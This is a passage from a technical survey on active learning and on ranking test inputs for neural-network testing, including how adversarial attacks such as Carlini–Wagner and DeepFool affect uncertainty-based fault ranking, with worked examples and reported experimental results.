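| 0.25 | − | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.375 | + | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.3125 | + | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

Each label halves the range that could contain the threshold, so getting the error below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, or ten for an error of 0.1%. With random sampling, it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or 1,000, to get one close enough to the threshold. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta points out that a task that needs a million random labels needs only about 20 chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the threshold as its standard example of what active learning can achieve.

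For other kinds of classifier, Dasgupta describes a cautious learner that queries any input on which members of the version space disagree. If some classifier gets every label right, this learner needs roughly $\theta d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ for random sampling. Here $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how widely near-correct classifiers differ:

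$$\theta = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P[\text{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}$$

$B(h^*, r)$ contains the classifiers that differ from the best one, $h^*$, on at most a share $r$ of the data. DIS is the region where at least two of them disagree. Thresholds that differ from the true one on at most a share $r$ of the data lie within $r$ of it on either side, so the region contains a share $2r$ of the data and $\theta$ is 2.

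The coefficient can be much larger. Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle and each classifier is a straight line that cuts off an arc as the positive class. The true positive arc holds only 1% of the inputs. Any other arc of the same size differs from it on at most 2% of the inputs, but together such arcs cover the whole circle, so $\theta$ is at least $1/0.02 = 50$. The learner gets only negative labels until it queries an input in the true arc, and each negative label rules out only the arcs that contain that input. It may need about 100 labels to find the true arc, so choosing which inputs to label saves little. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) accordingly describes exponential savings as possible "in some cases".

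### What the guarantees assume

The threshold example relies on noiseless labels and a single boundary. Results for querying near the boundary in higher dimensions need similar conditions.

Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007), in *Margin Based Active Learning*, study linear classifiers in two settings, one where some classifier in the family gets every label right, and one where labels may be noisy but only a limited share of inputs have labels close to a coin toss. Their best-known guarantees also assume that the data are spread evenly over a ball. Two nearly identical linear classifiers through the centre of such a ball disagree mostly in a thin band around the decision boundary, so labels from that band are enough to choose between them. Their learner draws random inputs from this band and narrows it each round.

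Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, need no particular shape of data. Their learner sees inputs one at a time and asks for a label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \mu\,|w \cdot x|}$$

where $w \cdot x$ is the classifier's raw score and the constant $\mu$ sets how strongly the learner favours uncertain inputs. With $\mu = 4$, an input on the boundary always gets a label, and one with a score of 5 gets a label about 5% of the time. If a linear classifier separates the classes with a gap between them, the expected error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $n$. Under enough label noise, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the noise level.

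In this bound, $n$ counts the inputs the learner has seen, not the labels it has requested. Labelling every input gives the same $1/n$ rate, so the theorem shows that the learner can skip most confident inputs and still converge, but it doesn't prove that doing so reduces the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. In experiments, though, the learner with $\mu = 4$ requested only about 40,000 labels for 200,000 synthetic inputs. Raising $\mu$ reduced the number of labels and barely changed the final test accuracy.

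Neither method simply selects the most uncertain inputs in order. Unlike a ranked list, Raj and Bach's learner gives every input some chance of being labelled.

### How the saving depends on the final error

In some reported experiments, uncertainty sampling gives a fivefold gain over random sampling, while in others it does worse. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, trace much of this variation to how accurate the classifier can eventually become. They define data efficiency as the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error, divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs.

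Their argument concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its raw score into a probability $\sigma$. How precisely a label pins down the weights depends on the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 where the model is 99% sure, so a label on the boundary counts for about 25 times as much. Uncertainty sampling gets 0.25 from each label, while random sampling gets the average over the data:

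$$\text{data efficiency} \approx \frac{1/4}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(1-\sigma)]}$$

If the model is calibrated, its chance of error on an input is $m$, the smaller of $\sigma$ and $1-\sigma$. Since $m$ is at most 0.5, the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma) = m(1-m)$ lies between $m/2$ and $m$. Its average therefore lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, written Err, which gives

$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} \lesssim \text{data efficiency} \lesssim \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

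If a classifier's error settles at 5%, uncertainty sampling needs between a tenth and a fifth as many labels as random sampling. At 25% error, it needs at least half as many labels and may need just as many.

A similar upper limit applies in testing. With two classes and a calibrated model, an input on the boundary has a 50% chance of being a fault, while a random input has a chance of Err. The top of a list sorted by uncertainty should therefore yield $1/(2\,\text{Err})$ times as many faults per label as random choice, or ten times as many for a model with 5% error.

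Mussmann and Liang prove their bounds for a simplified procedure, in the limit of many labels. The learner trains once on a random sample, then mostly selects inputs near the resulting boundary for labelling. The random sample must be large enough for this boundary to approach the right one. The simple form above also requires data that are symmetric across the boundary.

The pattern also held on 21 real datasets. With 100 random labels to start and 1,000 in total, data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the final error. Where that error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. Mussmann and Liang kept only datasets with fewer than 100 features, so there were always many more labels than features.

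### The region a learner never samples

A learner that queries only near its boundary can settle on the wrong boundary. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show this with four groups of inputs on a line. To put numbers on their example, place the groups as follows:

| Group | Position | Share of data | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 45% | − |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 5% | + |
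| 3 | 5 to 6 | 5% | − below 5.5, + above |
| 4 | 9 to 11 | 45% | + |

The learner must choose a single threshold, labelling points below it − and points above it +. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only the lower half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels. If it starts with ten, there is a 35% chance that all come from the two large groups. Suppose they do, with the highest known − at 1.8 and the lowest known + at 9. As before, training puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5.4. The learner queries 5.4, gets −, and moves the boundary to 7.2. The unlabelled input closest to the boundary is now at 6, which is +, so the boundary moves to 5.7. Every later query falls between 5.4 and 6, and the boundary converges to 5.5. This boundary misclassifies all of group 2, so the error stays at 5%, twice the minimum.

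More labels don't help, because the learner is confident that group 2 is − and never requests labels from that group. Dasgupta and Hsu call such a learner "not consistent", meaning it doesn't reach the best classifier even with infinitely many labels. The cause is sampling bias, in which the labelled inputs stop resembling the data as a whole.

With this training rule, the outcome depends on luck. If the lowest known + had been at 9.4, the first query would have been at 5.6 and returned +. The boundary would then have moved to 3.7, inside group 2, where queries would have revealed the learner's mistake. The learner also stays trapped only if group 3 has an unlimited supply of inputs. A pool of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them, and after labelling those the learner would move on to group 2.

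A tester with the same final model is better off. If the model's confidence grows with distance from 5.5, a list of 1,000 inputs sorted by uncertainty starts with the 50 in group 3, all of which the model gets right. The next 50 are group 2, and all are faults. The error rate goes from 0% to 100% and back to 0% as confidence rises, which violates the condition for a good ranking. But a tester keeps moving down the list, so they would find no faults with 50 labels and every fault with 100.

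Dasgupta explains that the cautious learner avoids the trap because, after the first labels, its version space still contains every threshold between the two large groups. Those thresholds disagree about group 2, so the learner can still query it. This protection is hard to reproduce with a neural network, whose version space is far too large to track. Dasgupta and Hsu's solution is to cluster the unlabelled data and then sample at random within clusters, which would give group 2 a share of the labels.

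Low uncertainty doesn't show that a learner has escaped the trap, because in the four-group example uncertainty can fall steadily while the error stays at 5%. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) proves that an upper bound on the model's remaining uncertainty falls faster with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) instead bounds the error, with a separate term for the mismatch between the queried inputs and the data.

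*On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on 22 real datasets, starting from a deliberately unrepresentative set of 100 labels split equally between the majority and minority classes. After another 900 labels, always querying the most uncertain inputs gave higher accuracy than random sampling on 15 datasets and lower accuracy on seven. Most of the gains were below one percentage point. The worst loss was on a forest-cover dataset, where accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 69.5% for random sampling. Choosing inputs partly at random removed nearly all of that gap. Five of the seven losses were on datasets where no method reached 70% accuracy, which fits Mussmann and Liang's finding that uncertainty sampling helps little when the final error is high.

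### Wrong labels near the boundary

Binary search is fragile if labels can be wrong. In the earlier example with a threshold at 0.3, suppose the annotator mistakenly labels 0.5 as −. The learner then searches only between 0.5 and 1, where every further label is +, and converges to 0.5. This leaves a permanent error of 20%, whereas a single mistake among 1,000 random labels would hardly matter.

Active learning saves far fewer labels when the method has to tolerate noise. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best classifier in the family, and suppose the learner's error must be within $\varepsilon$ of $\nu$. According to the bounds that Dasgupta surveys, any active learner needs on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, while random sampling needs $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to $100d$ and $1{,}000d$ labels. Active learning therefore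 reduces the number of labels by a factor of $1/\nu$, here ten, and this factor no longer grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Inputs near the boundary are often hard for people to label too, so uncertainty sampling may collect a disproportionate number of wrong labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested this with logistic regression on three two-class datasets: breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Each run started with 20 correct labels and grew to 120 labels. Uy corrupted up to 30% of the other labels, either uniformly at random or mainly on difficult inputs, and repeated every condition 100 times.

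With clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points over the run. On the tumour data, at six of the eight noise rates, label errors concentrated on difficult inputs reduced this advantage by about one point more than uniform errors did. Concentrated errors had no clear extra effect on the other two datasets. The average advantage never became negative, even with 30% noise.

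Uy also compared the two kinds of noise with uncertainty sampling collecting the same share of wrong labels under each. Errors near the boundary were no more harmful than errors elsewhere, and on the telescope data they were sometimes less harmful. The damage on the tumour data may therefore come from collecting more wrong labels. If so, having a second person check difficult inputs should help. All the wrong labels were simulated, and real annotators' mistakes may be more alike.

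Uncertainty sampling had another drawback on the telescope data, even with clean labels. After 120 labels, it had improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But at a cutoff that allowed 10% false alarms, the classifier detected 9.2 points fewer of the true signals than it did after random sampling. Training near the boundary had improved the decisions there but made the order of the probabilities worse, which matters to anyone who later ranks inputs by them.

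Testers face a simpler version of the problem, in which a wrong label can make a correct prediction look like a fault. Suppose that 40 of the 100 inputs at the top of a two-class list are faults, and annotators mislabel 10% of the faults and 10% of the other inputs. The tester will record about 42 faults, of which 36 are real and six are annotation mistakes.

### Many features and few labels

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) proves that querying inputs near the decision boundary can be worse than random sampling when there are many more features than labelled examples. This holds even if every label is correct and the learner selects inputs using the true boundary, so neither label noise nor a bad starting classifier can be the cause.

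A simplified calculation shows the reason. Suppose one feature determines the class and $D$ others are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has $n$ labelled inputs, each at distance $m$ from the true boundary, and $D$ is much larger than $n$. The irrelevant parts of any two inputs are then almost at right angles, so a linear classifier can fit every label using those parts alone. Logistic regression, trained for long enough, finds the classifier with the widest gap between the classes. The combined size of its weights on the irrelevant features, relative to its weight on the useful one, is about

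$$\frac{\sqrt{D/n}}{m}$$

With 1,000 irrelevant features and 100 labels, this ratio is 1.6 if the inputs lie at a distance of 2 from the boundary, and 15.8 if they lie at a distance of 0.2. The learned boundary is tilted from the true one by about 58 degrees in the first case and 86 degrees in the second. A tilt of 90 degrees would be no better than guessing. Inputs near the boundary differ very little in the one feature that matters, so the classifier learns mostly from the irrelevant features. Selecting inputs by their distance from the true boundary makes this worse because it picks inputs even closer to it.

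Țifrea and colleagues also ran logistic regression on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features. They started with six labels and, in most cases, stopped when the number of labels reached a quarter of the number of features. To keep noise out of the comparison, they removed inputs that a linear classifier trained on all the data got wrong. On most datasets, random sampling was more likely than uncertainty sampling to give the lower error over a wide range of budgets. Removing the quarter or half of the inputs closest to the decision boundary improved uncertainty sampling significantly. Core-set selection did better than uncertainty sampling, but often still worse than random sampling.

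These results are compatible with Mussmann and Liang's, whose experiments used at least ten labels per feature. Uncertainty sampling also usually overtook random sampling on Țifrea and colleagues' datasets once there were enough labels. They found that it performed poorly for deep networks on several image tasks, but their proof covers only linear classifiers, and they leave open whether the same mechanism explains the deep-network results.

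## What the theory predicts for adversarial inputs

The theorems about ranking and learning rest on assumptions that adversarial inputs usually violate. Without those assumptions, the theorems no longer guarantee a good ranking, but the ranking may still be good, depending on the formula for the score and how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes the input.

### What a lapsed guarantee means

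Sorting inputs from least to most confident gives the best order that confidence alone can provide if the error rate rises as confidence falls. A team can check this only on inputs that already have labels, and those usually resemble the training data. An attacker chooses inputs because the model gets them wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that most theory about classifiers that may decline to answer assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly until it makes up most of the test set.

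Suppose a model gives 100 natural inputs a top probability of 0.60 and another 1,000 a top probability of 0.99, and that it is calibrated on both groups. An attacker then adds 1,000 adversarial faults at one level or the other:

| Pool | Error rate at 0.60 | Error rate at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural inputs only | 40% | 1% |
| With 1,000 adversarial faults at 0.60 | 94.5% | 1% |
| With 1,000 adversarial faults at 0.99 | 40% | 50.5% |

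Calibration fails in both attacked pools. Sorting by uncertainty works even better than before if the new faults have a confidence of 0.60, but if their confidence is 0.99, the more confident group should be labelled first. This reversal also depends on the number of faults. With 200 adversarial faults at 0.99 instead of 1,000, the error rate in that group would be 17.5%, and the less confident group should still be labelled first.

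Some guarantees hold for arbitrary test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm examines all the unlabelled test inputs together and may reject some of them. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. If some classifier in the family gets every label right, the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the family is. DeepGini has no comparable guarantee. It scores each input separately, so a thousand copies of a confident error all get the same low score.

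### Where the attack stops

Researchers disagree about how well output-based rankings find adversarial inputs. Weiss and Tonella left such inputs out of their experiments because they thought including them would unfairly favour these rankings. They argue that most attacks make the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the model still gives other classes fairly high probabilities and the input is easy to spot. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, argue that uncertainty-based rankings concentrate on inputs near the decision boundary and neglect confident errors far from it. Both arguments can be right, because attacks move inputs different distances past the boundary.

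The relevant quantity is the gap $g$ between the raw score of the wrong class and that of its closest rival. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets this gap explicitly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the attack, adds the following term to the size of the change and minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

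Here $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The term stops falling once class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$. The original experiments used $\kappa = 0$, which puts the result at the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that another slight change could undo the misclassification. Raising $\kappa$ makes the model more confident in the wrong class, and *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) calls the results high-confidence adversarial examples.

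DeepFool, another minimal-perturbation attack, uses a different rule. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximate the classifier as linear, step to the nearest boundary and repeat until the label changes. They then enlarge the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses. In a linear model with two classes, the resulting gap is easy to calculate. If the correct class originally leads by $g_0$, the boundary is at distance $D$, and the attack moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ straight towards it, the wrong class ends up ahead by

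$$g = g_0\left(\frac{\epsilon}{D} - 1\right)$$

If the right class originally leads by 4, DeepFool's 2% overshoot puts the wrong class ahead by 0.08. Moving twice the distance to the boundary puts the wrong class ahead by 4, so the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. Moving 2.5 times the distance puts the wrong class ahead by 6.

A fixed-budget attack can therefore produce both kinds of error. With a budget of 5 and an original lead of 4, an image at distance 2 from the boundary ends with a gap of 6, while one at distance 4.9 ends with a gap of 0.08. These figures are only a guide, because real networks are not linear and projected gradient descent recalculates its direction at every step. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the target class's raw score changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its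 adversarial version.

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. How far the image ends up from the decision boundary depends on how that amount is chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* searched for the smallest amount that worked on each image, which leaves the image close to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one amount for a whole dataset, chosen so that the model got 90% of the images wrong. Images that started close to the boundary would end up well past it.

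An attacker can also deliberately continue after the label changes. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes typical attacks as stopping when the probability of the true class has fallen to 0.49 and that of another class has reached 0.51. The paper's search method first lowers the model's confidence until the model makes a mistake, then raises its confidence in that mistake until the top two probabilities differ by more than 0.7.

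### From the gap to the score

With two classes, the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Substituting this into DeepGini's two-class formula, $2q(1-q)$, gives

$$\text{DeepGini} = \frac{1}{1+\cosh g}, \qquad \cosh g = \frac{e^g + e^{-g}}{2}$$

The score is highest at $g = 0$ and falls as the gap grows. For large gaps it is close to $2e^{-g}$, so each unit increase in $g$ divides the score by about 2.7.

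| Input | Gap | Probability of the predicted class | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fault just past the boundary | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.499 |
| Adversarial fault with a small safety margin | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Correctly classified natural input | 4 | 0.982 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial fault far past the boundary | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.005 |
| Adversarial fault from a high-confidence attack | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

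*Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) used the gap of 0.2 when disguising malicious network traffic, to keep the traffic on the benign side of the boundary despite random network delays. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a much larger attack confidence, about 10, can raise the probability of the wrong class to almost 100%.

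DeepGini depends only on the size of the gap, because $\cosh g$ is the same whether the leading class is right or wrong. A fault therefore ranks behind every correctly classified input with a smaller gap. The fault at $g = 6$ comes after the correct input at $g = 4$, but it would come before a correct input at $g = 8$. How early faults appear in the ranking depends on how confident the model is in its mistakes compared with its correct predictions. The other three output-based scores would give the same order here.

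When there are more than two classes, an adversarial input that ends at a tie between two of them, with almost no probability left for the others, gets a DeepGini score of about 0.5. The maximum with ten classes is 0.9, so natural inputs with more evenly spread probabilities can rank higher. The margin score puts the tie at the front of the list. A large logit lead over the runner-up is also weaker evidence of confidence when there are many classes. With ten classes, a lead of 6 keeps DeepGini between 0.005 and 0.043, but with 1,000 classes the same lead can leave the top probability at only 0.29 if all the other classes are equally likely.

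### A pool of 120 inputs

Suppose a pool contains 100 natural inputs, of which ten are faults, and a ranking puts those ten first. Its APFD is 0.95, the maximum for this pool. Adding 20 adversarial inputs, all of them faults, makes 30 faults among 120 inputs.

If the attack stopped just past the boundary and all 30 faults come first, their positions add up to 465:

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{465}{120 \times 30} + \frac{1}{240} = 0.875$$

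This is the maximum for a pool in which a quarter of the inputs are faults. If the model is instead more confident in the adversarial faults than in any of its correct predictions, they occupy positions 101 to 120. The positions now add up to $55 + 2{,}210 = 2{,}265$, and

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{2{,}265}{120 \times 30} + \frac{1}{240} = 0.375$$

The ranking is now worse than a random order, even though it still orders the natural inputs perfectly. The tester finds ten faults in the first ten inputs labelled and none in the next 90.

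Very different rankings can also have the same APFD. It is 0.625 if half of the adversarial faults come first and half come last, but also if all 20 are in the middle, behind the natural faults and half of the correct predictions. A pool that mixes minimal-perturbation and fixed-budget attacks could therefore have an unremarkable APFD even though the ranking does very well on one kind of attack and very badly on the other.

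### Expected and actual gradients

DeepGini is also the expected squared length of the gradient with respect to the raw scores, which is only 0.005 for two classes and a gap of 6. Once someone labels the input and the model turns out to be wrong, the actual squared length is

$$\|p - e_y\|^2 = q^2 + q^2 = 2q^2 \approx 1.99$$

Dividing the actual value by the expected one shows how wrong the forecast was:

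$$\frac{2q^2}{2q(1-q)} = \frac{q}{1-q} = e^g$$

When the prediction is wrong, the actual squared gradient is only about 1.1 times the expected one at a gap of 0.1, but about 400 times at a gap of 6. For a correct prediction the ratio is $e^{-g}$, so labelling the natural input, whose gap is 4, gives a squared gradient of 0.0006 instead of the expected 0.035.

Among faults, the input whose label would change the raw scores most therefore gets the lowest priority. This is a problem for active learning as well as testing, because an uncertainty sampler would leave such inputs unlabelled, much like the group of inputs that Dasgupta and Hsu's learner never queries. The calculation covers only the size of the update, not whether it would improve the model.

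### Where the hidden activations land

Surprise scores compare an input's activations with those of training examples from the class the model predicts, which is the wrong class for an adversarial input. The score depends on whether the attack moves the input's activations close to those of that class's examples.

The one-neuron layer used earlier to compare surprise scores makes this concrete. Class A has training activations at 0 and 2, class B has one at 10, and the boundary is at 6. Suppose that the gap between the raw scores equals the distance from the boundary, and that an attack turns inputs of class A into predicted B's:

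| Input | Activation | DeepGini | DSA | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, classified correctly | 2.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 1.7 |
| Attack stops just past the boundary | 6.1 | 0.499 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| Attack ends among the examples of B | 9.9 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.9 |
| Attack goes far beyond B | 16 | 0.00009 | 0.75 | 18.9 |

DSA, LSA and DeepGini all rank the attack that stops at 6.1 ahead of the correct input and the one that ends at 9.9 behind it. Their rankings differ only for the fault with an activation at 16, where the model is extremely confident but there are no training examples nearby. DSA and LSA rank that fault first, while DeepGini ranks it last.

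Evidence suggests that real networks fall between the last two rows. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied networks trained until the last hidden layer's activations for each class clustered tightly around their mean. After a projected gradient descent attack, the activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the wrong class, but their lengths varied. The attack need not have moved the activations towards any particular wrong class, because it only raises the loss on the true class.

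If the direction matches and only the length differs, the choice of distance matters a lot. Li and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one before they estimate density, which would remove the difference. Dividing the distance by the spread within a class can make a small difference stand out. If the training activations of a class have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the nearest other class is 8 away, an input that is 1 away from the class lies ten standard deviations out, but its DSA is only about 0.13. But natural test inputs are also more scattered than training inputs, so a surprise score helps only if adversarial inputs deviate more than natural ones do.

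The choice of layer should matter too. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) describes adversarial activations as moving further from the true class with each layer, until they lie within the wrong class in the deep layers. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that most adversarial activations were close to the attacker's target class in the last convolutional layer. In early layers, Su and colleagues could assign about 40% of adversarial images to their true class by finding the nearest class mean.

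Suppose the one-neuron layer is an early layer and the attack leaves the activation at 2.5, among the examples of A, but the network predicts B. The nearest example of B is 7.5 away, so DSA is $7.5/8 = 0.94$ and LSA is 29.0. A confident error that looks ordinary in the last hidden layer could therefore look very surprising in an early one. But early layers separate the classes less well, so many correctly classified inputs may also look surprising there. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to be more surprising than natural ones. They tested each layer separately because earlier work had assumed that the deepest hidden layer was the most useful.

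An attacker who knows which score a tester uses can also target that score. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they studied.

### Testable predictions

- If attacks stop just past the boundary, output-based rankings should put adversarial faults near the front. With more than two classes, the margin score should do this most reliably.
- If attacks continue well past the boundary, all four output-based rankings should get worse together. They should fall below a random order when the model is more confident in most of the adversarial faults than in most of its correct predictions.
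- For the same model and images, raising $\kappa$ or the perturbation budget should be enough to turn a good ranking into a bad one, without any change in the type of attack.
- Natural errors with equally large gaps should be just as hard for output-based rankings to find.
- Surprise scores should beat output-based scores on confident errors only in layers where the activations lie further from the wrong class's training examples than natural activations usually lie from those of their own class.

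## What experiments on adversarial and confidently wrong inputs found

In the first tests of DeepGini, adversarial images were easy to find. Feng and colleagues attacked the 10,000 MNIST test digits in four ways and added the resulting 39,705 images to the originals. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method; BIM, which repeats that method in small steps; JSMA, which changes the few pixels that matter most to the prediction; and Carlini–Wagner. For one network, DeepGini's rescaled APFD rose from 0.984 on the original digits to 0.991 on the enlarged set.

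The rescaled APFD is also the chance that a randomly chosen fault is ranked ahead of a randomly chosen correct prediction. A score of 0.991 therefore means that the network was rarely more confident in an error than in a correct prediction. Roughly a quarter of the adversarial images came from BIM, which can push an image far past the decision boundary. If the network had been more confident in its errors on those images than in its correct predictions, the score could not have been much above 0.75. Either the BIM images stayed close to the boundary, or the network was even more confident about ordinary digits than about them.

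Weiss and Tonella attribute this success to minimal attacks, which leave the network's output uncertain and so favour output-based scores. They also object that attackers use the network's own operations to compute the changes to each input, so the results may not carry over to realistic inputs. On their mixture of ordinary and corrupted digits, DeepGini's APFD was 87.80%, more than ten percentage points lower than on adversarial digits.

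One score in that comparison is rescaled and the other is not. Networks got about 6% of the mixed set wrong, so a perfect order would have scored about 97%. Rescaling raises DeepGini's 87.80% to about 90%, which leaves most of the gap. The remaining gap fits the prediction that output-based rankings do well when attacks stop just past the boundary, although the two experiments also used different networks.

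### Confident errors added to ordinary test sets

The objection applies only to attacks that leave the output uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) deliberately generated errors in which the network was confident. They used two networks for each of five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and a set of traffic signs.

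Each search for a confident error started from a test image and used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. In each of up to 200 rounds, the algorithm kept the best of 200 altered copies, mixed pixels from other good copies and changed the results at random. The random changes affected contrast, brightness, blur and noise, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The search favoured copies with a high probability for the runner-up class while the network still classified them correctly, and for the new, wrong class once the label had changed. The target was a wrong prediction with a probability above 0.95, or above 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

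The labelling budget was 10% of the test set, and Hu and colleagues added one generated image for each label in the budget. For most collections, this meant 10,000 ordinary images, 1,000 generated ones and 1,000 labels. In a separate experiment, they added correctly classified images that looked uncertain. The table gives test relative coverage, averaged over the ten networks. The last column counts only the generated errors.

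| Ranking | Original test set | With uncertain correct images | With confident errors | Share of the confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| MaxP | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

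ATS selects inputs with varied patterns among their top three probabilities. PRIMA alters the inputs and the network, then learns from how the predictions change.

DeepGini and MaxP scored 0.00 on the confident errors for all ten networks. Random selection found 9% of them, since 1,000 labels cover one eleventh of 11,000 images. This is the clearest confirmation that output-based rankings can do worse than chance on confident errors. Such errors can also be produced without the network's gradients, since the search used only the network's output probabilities for the altered images.

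The fall in DeepGini's overall score from 0.69 to 0.45 is harder to interpret, because adding 1,000 faults also changes the maximum number a tester could find. One of the MNIST networks misclassified 113 of the original images, and DeepGini found about 107 of them, for a score of 0.95. Adding the generated faults raised the maximum to 1,000, so the same 107 faults would give a score of 0.11, which is what Hu and colleagues report. On an SVHN network that already had more than 1,000 faults, DeepGini scored 0.57 both before and after the generated faults were added. It still found the natural faults but missed all the new ones.

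The DSA result seems inconsistent with how DSA works. DSA scores each test image by comparing it with the training data, so adding other test images can't change that image's score. On the second SVHN network, DSA found about 286 of the 415 natural faults before the generated images were added. Afterwards it found about 130 faults, roughly 90 generated and 40 natural. But 90 new images can push at most 90 old ones out of the top 1,000, so at least 196 natural faults should have remained. Hu and colleagues suggest that the generated images changed the distances between the test and training data, but the distances for the original images would stay the same. An error in the experiment seems more likely, so DSA's 0.09 is weak evidence about how surprise-based methods rank confident errors.

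The table leaves out two methods, MCP and TestRank, because the preprint gives conflicting figures for them on the original test sets (0.47 and 0.93 for MCP, 0.25 and 0.76 for TestRank). The average drops that the paper reports depend on these figures, so they are unreliable too. TestRank's apparent success at finding confident errors, with an average of 0.14, comes mostly from one network, where it found 87% of them. Its average over the other nine networks was about 0.06.

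### Correct predictions that look uncertain

The second experiment searched for the opposite kind of input, images that the network still classified correctly but with low confidence. For the ten-class datasets, this meant a top probability of at most 0.5 and a lead of at most 0.01 over the runner-up. MaxP's coverage fell from 0.70 to 0.09, which is below random selection. This 87% fall is the largest in the study, and the journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), repeats it.

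The size of the fall depends on the experiment's design. The pool held as many misleading images as the tester could label, so they could fill MaxP's entire budget. With twice the budget, a tester would get past them and reach the natural faults, as they eventually would with the correctly classified group in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. If the budget is fixed, someone could hide a model's faults either by making them look confident or by flooding the pool with correct but low-confidence predictions.

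DeepGini did slightly better than MaxP, at 0.14. This may be because the top two classes are nearly tied on the misleading images, and DeepGini gives a higher score to natural faults whose probability is spread over three or more classes. Among the methods that had worked well on the original sets, PRIMA and ATS had the smallest drop in performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that an image near the boundary may keep its label when PRIMA alters it, in which case PRIMA does not flag it as a fault.

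They also tested retraining. They split each pool in half, selected 10% of one half for labelling, retrained the network on those images together with its training data, and measured accuracy on the other half. The figures are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Selection | Original images | With uncertain correct images | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.62 | −0.97 | +0.54 |
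| DeepGini | +4.04 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
| MaxP | +3.91 | +0.40 | +2.28 |
| DSA | +2.32 | −1.30 | +0.32 |

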